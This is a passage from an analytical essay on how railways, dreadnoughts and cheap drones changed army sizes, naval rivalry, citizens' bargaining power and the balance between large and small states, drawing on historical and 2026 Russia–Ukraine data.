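### Army sizes since 1600

Onorato and colleagues tested how much railways mattered using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table shows the size of these powers' armed forces in years when they were at war.

| Century | Average size | Average share of population | Highest share |
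|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The 19 per cent figure is for Sweden in 1632, when much of its army was foreign. The next highest share that century was 5.6 per cent.

After 1859, when France became the first power to make significant use of railways in a war, wartime forces were on average 2 million men larger than before, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. Onorato and colleagues found no similar increase after the French Revolution of 1789. Even in France, the army of 1812 was 2.7 per cent of the population, only 1.6 times the share in 1747. By 1918 the share was about 16 per cent. These findings somewhat weaken the idea that French conscription in the 1790s made armies too large for states that hired their soldiers to match.

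Much else changed after 1859, so they also looked at the length of each country's railways. An extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after controlling for population, income, literacy and democracy. Literacy, which they used as a rough measure of nationalism, was generally associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive. This suggests that nationalism was of limited use to a government that could not feed its volunteers.

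If governments that wanted large armies built more railways, the estimated effect of railways on army size could be too high. Onorato and colleagues reply that states expecting a war tended to nationalize their railways, and that nationalized networks then grew more slowly than private ones. If so, preparation for war should not inflate the estimate.

Track length accounts for more of the jump in army size after 1859 than of the jump in the share of people who served. Controlling for it reduces the jump in army size from 2 million men to about 220,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The jump in the share falls only from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2 and remains statistically significant, so other changes must account for more than half of it. Track length is also a crude measure of mobilization capacity, since it would have favoured France in 1870.

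The trend reversed after 1970, when wartime forces were on average 1.2 million smaller and their share of the population fell by 2 percentage points, back to roughly its level before railways. Onorato and colleagues think precise long-range weapons are the main reason. A state that can hit a target from hundreds of kilometres away has less need to gather soldiers near it, and a large gathering of soldiers is a good target.

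Their evidence on cruise missiles is much weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the apparent effect of cruise missiles disappears when the two world wars are excluded. With all the controls, acquiring cruise missiles is associated with a reduction of 3.3 to 3.7 million soldiers. That is more than the average wartime force of the twentieth century, so the estimate must also reflect other changes. The results for nuclear weapons, for example, are similar.

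### Supply beyond the railhead

Van Creveld doubts that railways changed supply this much. In *Supplying War* (1977), he argued that until 1914 an army could feed itself only by staying on the move and taking food from the surrounding countryside.

The difficulty was getting supplies from the railhead to the army. Suppose 200,000 men each eat three pounds of food a day, or 300 tons in total. Two of Kelley's trains could bring this to the railhead. If the army is fifteen miles further on, a wagon needs two days to get there and back, so 300 wagons can keep the men fed. At sixty miles the round trip takes eight days and the army needs 1,200 wagons, not counting those for ammunition or for the animals' fodder on the way.

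Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870 both fit his argument. In 1870 Moltke sent the soldiers ahead of their supplies. HistoryNet reports that the army moved faster than its supplies, as it had in 1866, and that the gap between the men and their forward depots widened in France.

Other historians think van Creveld generalized too far. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* notes that the book deals with only a handful of countries, and John Lynn believes that van Creveld's omission of the American experience probably distorted some of his conclusions. Kelley considers the American Civil War the first major war in which railways played a decisive part throughout. His cases include the Union army's capture of Atlanta in 1864. He finds that Prussia learned only some of the American lessons and otherwise fell back on older methods. If he is right, the supply failures of 1870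 reflect Prussian choices as well as the limits of railways. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Germans also used captured French lines to keep up their siege of Paris.

The figures on army size give van Creveld some support. The average share of the population serving barely rose between the eighteenth century and the nineteenth, and doubled only in the twentieth. We would expect this if railways before 1914 could deliver large armies but could not feed them for long once they advanced. During the trench warfare of the First World War, the front in France moved little, so trains could keep supplying millions of men near it.

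### What soldiers could ask for in return

A ruler who needs millions of people to fight and work for him may have to offer them something in return. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal as their military participation ratio rises, meaning the share of the population that takes part in the military effort. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni suggest that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites took less for themselves and provided more public services so that people would accept war. Railways and rifles could therefore have concentrated power in fewer states while spreading it more widely among the people of each state.

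The vote is the easiest concession to check. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) studied countries from 1817 onward where some men still could not vote. They found 47 occasions when a country extended the vote to more social classes of men. In a given year, a country without conscription had about a 1.5 per cent chance of doing this, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. The peacetime difference could easily be random.

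Ingesson and colleagues conclude that the vote was part of a bargain with the men who had to fight, given in return for the risks they took. They found no sign that conscription led to other democratic reforms, even just after a war, as it should have if governments were acting out of fear that returning soldiers could use their training to start a revolution. Conscription also had no link to votes for women alone, which suggests that it was not simply a mark of countries that were liberalizing anyway.

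Britain fits this pattern well, since it introduced conscription in 1916 and gave all men the vote in 1918. Women over 30 who met a property requirement also got the vote, mainly because of their war work. In 1917, Canada extended the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses.

Germany fits less well, although Ingesson and colleagues use it as an example. Bismarck gave all German men the vote in 1871, after the war with France, but Prussia had introduced universal conscription more than half a century earlier, in 1813, when it was fighting Napoleon. The data include only 47 extensions of the vote, and fewer still in countries that were conscripting men for a war at the time, so a few cases like Britain may account for much of the result.

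There is also good evidence that governments extended the vote because they feared revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European countries tended to do so when revolutionary events nearby made a revolution at home seem more likely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. A government could have had both reasons, particularly near the end of a long war.

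Scheve and Stasavage, who worked with Onorato on army sizes, make a similar argument about taxes. Conscription is a tax on young men that takes their time and sometimes their lives, while a factory owner may stay at home and profit from war orders. According to Ingesson and colleagues' summary, Scheve and Stasavage conclude that twentieth-century governments raised taxes on the rich to compensate for this. The mass wars coincided with more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the richest people. But the wars also destroyed much property and left governments short of money, so both changes might have happened even if governments had not been trying to compensate for conscription.

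Conscripts' bargaining power had limits. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made coups no less likely, although many people had expected conscripts to protect democracy by refusing to take part. Conscripts in France did disobey officers who were trying to overthrow President de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but conscripts in Chile helped the army overthrow an elected government in 1973. Soldiers in a large organization may find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and professional officers keep most of the military expertise.

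If people gained rights because the state needed their military service, their position could weaken when armed forces need fewer people. So far, governments that stopped needing conscripts have not usually taken the vote back. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and men in both countries kept the vote. People who do not yet have such rights may find them harder to win, since they can no longer offer military service in exchange.

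## Industrial and organizational capacity: the dreadnought race

Conscription was little help at sea. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, needed a crew of about 700, fewer men than an infantry battalion. But it cost nearly £1.8 million, and only a country with large shipyards, steelworks and gun factories could build a ship like it. Several other governments bought dreadnoughts, as all battleships of the type were soon called, from foreign yards. We can therefore compare what builders and buyers gained from the same weapon.

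### What the new ship changed

A typical battleship of 1900 had four heavy guns and many smaller ones. Gunners found the range by watching where their shells splashed, and they could not tell the splashes apart when guns of several sizes fired at once. The Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to either side. Steam turbines made it about three knots faster than older battleships, so its captain could often choose the distance at which to fight. The naval annual Jane's Fighting Ships rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships.

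The idea was public. In 1903, Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval engineer, had proposed in the same annual a ship armed only with the largest guns. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, other navies' designers had thought of such ships before the Dreadnought, and Admiral John Fisher, its main promoter, saw cost-effectiveness as its chief advantage.

When Britain launched Dreadnought, it reduced the value of its own large lead in older battleships, but it still had the shipyards and tax revenue to build new ones. Suppose Britain has 40 old battleships and Germany has 20, and Britain can build four new ones a year and Germany two. If the old ships become worthless overnight, the two navies are briefly equal, but after five years Britain has 20 new ships and Germany has 10. A new weapon that makes old ones obsolete helps a challenger only if the challenger can build it as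 fast as the leader.

Germany also had to pay to widen the Kiel Canal, which joins its Baltic and North Sea coasts, because dreadnoughts were too big for it. Engineers did not finish the work until the summer of 1914.

### Why Britain stayed ahead

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. (Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers had guns similar to those of battleships but gave up armour for speed.) According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), he thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and make Britain accept it as an equal. Germany planned three of the new ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908.

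In March 1909 the British government announced that German industry had nearly caught up with Britain's. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, said that Germany had fourteen slips (the sloping berths where yards build hulls) large enough for a dreadnought and was building three more. Germany had had almost none two years earlier, as an opponent reminded him in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1910). Britain had seventeen such slips and could adapt two more, according to a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

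Britain had also relied on building faster. If a British yard needs 24 months to build a ship and a German yard needs 30, Britain can start six months later and finish at the same time. According to another cable in Papers Past, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, now said this advantage had gone. A shortage of guns, armour or gun mountings (the heavy machinery that aims the guns) could delay a ship even when a slip was free. Arthur Lee, an opposition politician, claimed that the German firm Krupp could make more of these than all the great British firms together, according to The Spectator (1909).

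Germany had nine dreadnoughts in April 1912, fewer than the British forecasts. McKenna's figures, again in Papers Past, had implied that it might have seventeen by then, and the opposition leader Arthur Balfour had thought twenty-one possible.

Germany had enough slips to build dreadnoughts faster than it did. A hull usually spent less than a year on a slip, so both Germany and Britain could have launched a dozen or more dreadnoughts a year. Germany never ordered more than four in a year. Britain's highest order was eight, in 1909, not counting two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. In May of that year, McKenna told Parliament that British yards could handle any reasonably conceivable number of orders (Hansard 1909).

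Money was the tighter limit. McKenna asked for £40.6 million for the navy in 1910–11 (Hansard, 1910), nearly twice the £22 million that a speaker in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1908-9* (1908) had expected Germany to spend in 1910. British ships may also have been somewhat cheaper. Germany's first dreadnoughts, the Nassau class, cost about 37 million marks (£1.8 million) each, much the same as HMS *Dreadnought*. But the later British Orions cost about £1.9 million each, compared with £2.2 million for German Helgolands of similar size. The two governments may not have counted the same items, and even a 15 per cent saving would have mattered much less than the difference in budgets.

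Germany had 67 million people to Britain's roughly 45 million, and by 1913 it made more than twice as much steel, but Britain found it easier to raise money for ships. The "People's Budget" of 1909 put new taxes on high incomes and land to pay for dreadnoughts and social programmes. The House of Lords rejected it, and the government had to fight an election before it became law in April 1910. The German states kept most direct taxes for themselves, so the central government depended heavily on customs duties and taxes on consumer goods. Its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bülow resigned in 1909 after parliament refused to accept an inheritance tax.

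In Gennaioli and Voth's terms, the German government faced more resistance at home to raising additional revenue. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) describes this kind of rivalry as one in which the challenger concentrates limited resources against a state defending a dominant position. Germany could not concentrate its resources on its navy because it also needed a large army against France and Russia, whereas Britain kept a small one.

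### What the race cost, and when Germany gave way

The table compares the fleets when war broke out in 1914. The battleship figures come from History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, and the figures that include unfinished ships come from 1914-1918-online. Other counts differ by a few ships, mostly because some ships were just entering service.

| Ships counted | Britain | Germany | German ships per 100 British |
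|---|---|---|---|
| Completed dreadnought battleships | 20 | 13 | 65 |
| Completed battleships and battlecruisers | 29 | 17 | 59 |
| All of these, including ships under construction | 45 | 26 | 58 |

Germany's 17 ships to Britain's 29 came to about 59 per 100, not far below the 67 Tirpitz had wanted. But under the square law, which Lanchester expected to fit best at sea, 29 ships have almost three times the fighting strength of 17 equally good ones. Tirpitz had also counted on Britain having to guard against France and Russia around the world, but Britain settled its main quarrels with both between 1904 and 1907 and brought more of its fleet home.

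Historians usually say that Germany gave way in 1912. A new navy law that year aimed for 41 battleships, but the government was by then more worried about Russia and put the army first. Talks with Britain also failed that year because neither side would accept limits it thought favoured the other. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided almost as soon as it began, although Germany's naval leaders were still reluctant to admit defeat in 1914.

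The race led to higher taxes and a constitutional crisis in Britain. It left Germany with a budget deficit and made an enemy of Britain. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry* argues that the usual story of the race relies on dated scholarship, and many naval historians now think that Britain was building to defend a worldwide empire as well as to respond to Germany. If so, the number of ships on each side is a better guide to what the two countries could afford than to how they reacted to each other.

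### Dreadnoughts for sale

Brazil ordered three dreadnoughts from British yards and received the first, the Minas Geraes, in January 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had one. It paid about $8.9 million (£1.8 million) for it, close to what the Royal Navy had paid for the Dreadnought. A buyer could therefore benefit from the low costs of a large shipbuilding industry without having one, which goes against the part of premise (3) about price. Argentina ordered two larger ships from American yards for about £2.2 million each, and Chile ordered two from Britain.

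The Minas Geraes needed a crew of 900. Brazil's navy forced many of its sailors into service. Its officers were nearly all white and its sailors mostly Black, and the officers still had sailors flogged 22 years after Brazil abolished slavery. In November 1910, after a sailor on the Minas Geraes received a reported 250 lashes, the crew rebelled. Sailors took over both of the new dreadnoughts and other warships, killed several officers and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro unless the government ended flogging. Congress voted them an amnesty within four days. The government then broke its promise and dismissed many of the sailors, leaving the ships short of trained men.

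Flogging would have caused trouble on any ship, but the dreadnoughts put so much firepower in so few ships that a couple of crews could threaten the capital to force the government to meet their demands. Orwell classed battleships as tyrannical weapons. On the whole he was probably right, since no group of rebels could build one, but a government still needs hundreds of sailors on each ship to obey it.

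Upkeep was the longer-lasting problem. When Brazil joined the First World War in 1917, it offered its dreadnoughts to the British fleet, and Britain declined because the ships were in poor condition and lacked modern equipment for aiming their guns. The São Paulo went to the United States for a refit the following year, and fourteen of its eighteen boilers failed on the way.

A small fleet is also harder to keep ready. Suppose every battleship spends three months of the year in dock. A navy with two ships that docks them in turn has only one available for half the year, while a navy with twenty can dock five at a time and always have fifteen. The small navy can therefore count on half its ships and the large one on three-quarters, even though both paid the same price for each ship. A navy also needs a dockyard and a gunnery school whether it has two battleships or twenty, and the larger navy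 can spread their cost over more ships.

None of the three South American navies gained much over the others, because each country's purchases led its neighbours to buy ships too. All three countries paid prices that only a few richer ones could easily afford.

### One battleship and three governments

Brazil's third dreadnought, the Rio de Janeiro, had fourteen heavy guns, more than any other battleship. While it was being built, Brazil's income from coffee and rubber fell, and in December 1913 Brazil sold the ship to the Ottoman Empire for £2.75 million. The Ottomans wanted it for a possible war with Greece and renamed it Sultan Osman. Many ordinary people had given money to the Ottoman navy.

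In early August 1914, about 500 Turkish sailors were waiting on the River Tyne to take the ship home. Britain was about to go to war with Germany, and Winston Churchill, the minister now responsible for the navy, ordered British forces to seize the ship. They also took a second Ottoman dreadnought, the Reşadiye. In September, Britain bought the more complete of Chile's two ships. All three fought in the British fleet at Jutland in 1916.

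Britain's export business had given it a reserve of battleships that other governments were paying for. British newspapers and pressure groups had seen the possibility in 1909, when Papers Past reported a call for Britain to buy Brazil's warships in case they went to Germany. Chile got its ship back in 1920, but the Ottomans never got theirs. Argentina received both of its dreadnoughts because the United States was still neutral, so a buyer's risk depended on who its supplier was and whom the supplier might fight. (Countries that rent computing power or import advanced chips run a comparable risk.)

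The Ottomans found another supplier within days. Germany gave them the battlecruiser Goeben and the cruiser Breslau, which had just escaped the British in the Mediterranean. The ships flew the Ottoman flag but kept their German crews and a German admiral. In October he led them in an attack on Russian ports, with the approval of the Ottoman war minister, and Russia declared war. The Ottoman and German governments had already been negotiating an alliance when Britain seized the battleships, and they signed it in secret on 2 August, though some accounts blame the seizure, which did cause anger, for pushing the Ottomans towards Germany.

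### Money and organization in Horowitz's theory

The adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* uses two variables to predict who benefits from a new form of warfare. Financial intensity is the money adoption takes, which depends on unit cost and on whether civilian industry already makes similar things. Organizational capital is an armed force's capacity to change how it works. Horowitz looks for it in forces that experiment, define their purpose broadly, and have not had decades to develop rigid habits.

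| | Little organizational change needed | Much organizational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to adopt | Spreads quickly, and nobody keeps much of a lead | Favours flexible newcomers, including small states and armed groups |
| Expensive to adopt | Favours states that are already rich | Few adopt it, and whoever masters it first keeps a long lead |

For an established naval power, a dreadnought belongs at the bottom left. It cost more than an older battleship but did much the same job in the same kind of fleet, so the theory predicts that rich naval powers will keep their lead and that other states will look for allies, find a counter or stay neutral. The Anglo-German race fits this prediction well. The aircraft carrier described in the first section belongs at the bottom right, because navies had to reorganize around it.

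Brazil fits the table less neatly. Its navy had few trained engineers and unwilling crews, so it had to change far more than the Royal Navy did to use the same kind of ship. How much a buyer must change to use a weapon depends on its existing organization as well as on the weapon.

Organizational capital is also hard to measure. Horowitz applied his theory to suicide bombing as well as to battleships, and used a terrorist group's age to estimate its flexibility. His critics argue in the international security forum H-Diplo/ISSF that the group's size would be a better measure. If two plausible measures rank the same organizations differently, a researcher who already knows which organizations adopted an innovation can too easily choose the measure that fits the theory. Financial intensity is easier to check because battleship prices were recorded.

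### Whether copying has become harder

German yards began the Nassau in 1907, and it entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the Dreadnought. It still had piston engines and its guns were slightly smaller, but the ships were comparable. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) contrasts Germany's quick success with China's long struggle to match American jet fighters.

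Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage, because they can copy what others paid to develop. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that this advantage has shrunk as weapons have become far more complex. Stolen plans may show the shape of a part but not provide the experience needed to make it reliable or to fit it together with thousands of others. Global trade and better communications make it easier to find information and components, but Gilli and Gilli think complexity has cancelled out this benefit.

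*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes a jet engine with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure as unacceptable for a fighter with only one engine, such as the American F-35. If the figure means one failure per thousand flights, 100 aircraft that each fly 200 times a year would suffer twenty engine failures annually. A country that copied the engine but achieved only 99.9 per cent reliability would therefore still lack a usable fighter.

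Gilli and Gilli wrote this in reply to the political scientist Robert Farley, who had discussed their argument a month earlier in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). Farley accepted that the argument is strong for the most advanced weapons, but pointed out that many of the weapons whose spread worries governments, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to make. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the original article.

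Some American defence analysts were less confident about their country's lead. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, wrote that China's technology was advancing as fast as its economy and that China might match the United States, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. NDU Press (2022) quotes two officials, Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who had written in 2019 that the reach of China's weapons would make American military primacy hard to restore. China has since built many J-20 stealth fighters and fitted them with Chinese engines. The larger fleet and new engines do not prove that the J-20 equals an American fighter, but China does not need an equal fighter if its missiles can keep American ships and aircraft at a distance.

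If Gilli and Gilli are right, premise (1), that the technology becomes available to many actors, is often false for the best modern weapons. Almost any government could get a dreadnought, so the dreadnought race is a better test of what happens when a weapon is widely available.

### Mines, torpedoes and submarines

Far cheaper weapons could still sink a dreadnought. In May 1904, during its war with Russia, Japan lost two of its six battleships to mines in one day. In September 1914, one old German submarine sank three large British cruisers in just over an hour. A month later, the British dreadnought Audacious hit a German mine off Ireland and sank. Germany could build more than a dozen small submarines for the price of one battleship.

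The Ottomans used mines too. In March 1915 a British and French fleet tried to force its way through the Dardanelles, the strait that leads towards Constantinople. Britain had taken the Ottomans' dreadnoughts, but a small minelayer, the Nusret, had recently laid a line of 26 mines. The fleet lost three old battleships in the attempt and did not try again. Shore guns had helped by keeping minesweepers away.

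Such weapons changed how the large navies fought. By 1912, according to 1914-1918-online, Britain had shifted from planning for a decisive battle to planning a blockade of Germany. Keeping battleships close to the German coast had become too dangerous, so the fleet waited far to the north and closed the exits from the North Sea. At Jutland, 28 British dreadnought battleships met 16 German ones. When German destroyers launched torpedoes, the British commander turned away rather than risk his battleships, and the German fleet got home. Britain lost more ships and men than Germany but maintained the blockade.

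Germany then relied mainly on submarines. In April 1917 they sank more than 800,000 tons of merchant shipping, and British leaders feared the country would run out of food. Losses fell after Britain began sending merchant ships in escorted convoys. The submarine campaign had also helped bring the United States into the war, along with its shipyards and navy. But submarines could not escort German merchant ships across the Atlantic, and most of Germany's overseas trade remained cut off until after the armistice.

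## Cheap weapons in large numbers: drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Mines and torpedoes let weak navies threaten battleships they could never have built. Small drones have played a similar role on land since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine started the war with less than a third of Russia's population and about a tenth of its economic output. Both sides could buy drone parts from the same Chinese factories. If a widely available weapon favours the larger power, Russia should have gained more from drones than Ukraine.

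### What almost anyone can buy

The simplest drone at the front is a camera quadcopter of the kind photographers use, such as the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI. Soldiers use it to watch the enemy, correct artillery fire and drop grenades.

First-person-view (FPV) drones come from the hobby of drone racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone, which carries an explosive charge, into the target. A workshop can build one from a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller, the circuit board that keeps the drone steady. The flight controller runs free open-source software such as Betaflight or ArduPilot.

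The Shahed, which Russia builds under the name Geran, is a small pilotless aeroplane designed in Iran. It carries a warhead to a target hundreds of kilometres away and explodes there. Building it in quantity takes a factory, but it is cheap for a long-range weapon. Most estimates put the price of the basic model in the tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million.

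FPVs cost far less. RANE's *Drones Are Redefining Asymmetric Warfare* (2025) describes how Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 FPVs, at $600 to $1,000 each. American officials told reporters that the attack hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. The drones cost at most $117,000 in total, much less than a single bomber, but that figure excludes the cost of a year and a half of secret preparation.

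Many drones miss, so a hit costs more than a single drone. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, claims that his units flew 435,700 strike missions in the autumn of 2026 and hit 188,145 targets, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is 2.3 missions per target. He also claims that they killed or wounded 50,289 Russians, at an average cost of $1,050 each. That would come to only about $120 per strike mission, less than the price of an FPV drone. Some drones drop bombs and return, which lowers the average, but the $1,050 probably also leaves out the cost of missions against vehicles and other targets.

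### From workshops to mass production

Volunteers and small firms built many of the early drones, often with donated money, and *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) mentions the nickname "crowdfunding war". The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, 183 new companies registered in the industry in 2024.

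Figures for 2026 are harder to compare, and all are claims or plans. In March an official said Ukraine planned to make more than 7 million drones that year (Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components*). In July President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026)). In November a serviceman and former member of parliament estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026, not counting other types (UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026)). The Financial Times reported a much lower figure, a plan for at least 3 million FPVs, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine* (2026).

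Delivery figures are more reliable than plans, though they also come from the government. In October the defence ministry said that its agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported this as a 370 per cent rise in production. The ministry's figure is a rise of almost 270 per cent, and it covers deliveries to one agency, which can grow faster than national output if the agency takes over purchases that volunteers or army units used to make.

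Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia planned to produce 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. The Financial Times puts the figure at 3.5 million. On either figure, neither country seems to have a large lead in small drones.

Most of the published figures for Russia's long-range drones come from Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) and NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). Leaked documents from the Russian state company Rosatom, reported in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), provide a partial check. They describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and so raise output by 78 per cent, which implies output of about 36,000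 a year before the expansion.

| 2026 | Geran strike drones a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | Ukrainian claim (UNN) |
| August | 5,800, of which 3,000 have jet engines | Ukrainian claim (UNN) |
| September | 3,000 | Calculated from leaked Russian documents (Vivdych) |
| October | 6,000, of which 4,000 have jet engines | Ukrainian claim (NV) |

The leaked documents imply a production rate only half as high as the Ukrainian figures. The documents may reflect older output, or Ukrainian intelligence may be overestimating. El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the August estimate, though it fits other signs that Russian production is expanding.

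Ukrainian intelligence estimates that in October Russia was making about 10,000 long-range drones a month, or 330 a day, including reconnaissance drones and decoys made of plywood and foam. In January, Syrskyi said Russia was planning to produce 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026). He must have meant long-range drones, because Russia makes far more FPVs than that. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and had its own plan for 1,000 a day (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). On Ukrainian figures, then, both countries were at about a third of their targets.

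### Parts from China

Drone factories need motors, batteries, cameras and chips, and China makes most of the world's supply. Direct shipments from China fell from almost 90 per cent of Ukraine's drone-part imports in early 2024 to 28 per cent between January and August 2026, according to AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal*. But many parts that customs records list as Polish or Czech were probably made in China.

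Ukrainian firms have replaced imports of the simpler parts first. The head of one drone company told Defense Daily that Ukraine makes 80 to 90 per cent of parts such as motors, frames and radios. Their components are harder to replace. Ukraine can assemble batteries but imports the cells, and its motors need imported magnets. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal-camera sensors a year, while Ukraine needs 4 million (UA.News' *China's share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%* (2026)). The founder of TAF Industries, a large manufacturer, said that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount.

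China has tightened its export controls on drones and related equipment since 2023. In October 2025 a Ukrainian industry representative said China had also begun to block sales to Poland and the Baltic states because they were passing parts to Ukraine (Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route* (2025)). The controls caused delays and raised prices, but parts kept reaching Ukraine.

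Russia depends on China as well. NATO estimated that 80 per cent of the electronics in Russian drones came from Chinese sources by early 2025. But Russia, unlike Ukraine, has little reason to fear that China will favour the other side.

Optical fibre shows what this difference is worth. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass thread behind it as it flies, and the pilot's commands travel along the thread, so the enemy cannot jam them. The price of suitable fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material* (2026). For a drone with a range of 30 kilometres, the fibre then costs about $900 instead of $120, probably more than everything else on board. (Data centres for AI use the same material and have added to the shortage.)

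A Ukrainian trader told the Financial Times that Russia has an advantage because it buys centrally, in large batches, and directly from Chinese suppliers under agreements with them. Ukraine buys through hundreds of companies and middlemen. One Ukrainian manufacturer paid a Chinese factory $5 a kilometre for optical fibre, and the factory then demanded another $20 before it would send it (EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*). This is the advantage described in premise (3), that a large buyer can get a scarce complement more easily. Politics also explains part of Russia's advantage, because some Chinese firms refuse to sell to Ukraine at all (Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage*).

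Direct trade figures overstate Russia's advantage in fibre supply. In August 2025 China sent Russia 528,000 kilometres of fibre and Ukraine only 116 kilometres, enough for about six drones with a range of 20 kilometres. Yet by early 2026 Ukraine's army was getting more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, which at that range would need a million kilometres of fibre a month. Nearly all of this fibre must have come through other countries.

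Russia's only optical fibre plant could make about 4 million kilometres a year until Ukrainian drones flew 1,400 kilometres to attack it in April and May 2025 (Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul*).

### Pilots, jamming and the short life of a design

A hobbyist can learn to fly an FPV drone at home, but a pilot at the front also has to get past jamming, find targets and stay hidden. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the people and organisations around the drone, including soldiers, volunteers, drone schools and charities, matter more than the drone itself. A country that bought the same drones without these people and organisations would get much less from them.

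Each side therefore targets the other's pilots. Syrskyi claims that Ukrainian drones suppressed more than 7,700 Russian pilot positions in April 2026. He also says that Russia intended to double its drone forces to more than 160,000 people during the year (Lanchukovska, in *In 2026, Russia plans to double the number of unmanned systems troops*). A large population makes such growth easier. But drone crews work from cover, and Brovdi reports that only 82 of his soldiers were killed in the autumn of 2026, so a smaller country may be able to keep its best pilots alive for a long time.

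Re: Russia (2025) calls the FPV drone the Kalashnikov of the 21st century. Orwell thought a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no countermeasure to it, and new countermeasures to FPVs keep appearing. The pilot of an ordinary FPV controls it by radio. An enemy that captures a drone or finds its frequency can build jammers that drown out the signal, and the pilot loses control. Manufacturers then change the frequency, and the enemy adjusts its jammers. A design that works well may be nearly useless two months later.

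Fibre-optic drones avoided jamming, which started another round of adaptation. Meduza (2025) describes a first phase of Mavics and larger reconnaissance drones, a second of FPVs and heavy bomber drones, and a third of fibre-optic drones. Long-range drones go through similar changes. In 2026 Russia shifted production towards jet-powered Gerans, which fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, because Ukrainian machine-gun crews had become good at shooting down the slower ones. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles. Its defence minister claimed in January that factories were making more than 1,500 a day (UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026)).

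The ability to adapt quickly is therefore another complement to cheap drones. An analyst told AP that Ukrainian firms can redesign a locally made drone or part within days, while a change that goes through a foreign supply chain can take months. A pilot who sees a drone fail can phone the engineer who will fix it. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry cleared 413 drones for use, 30 per cent more than a year earlier (Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry increases drones cleared for frontline use by nearly a third* (2026)).

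### Small workshops or large factories

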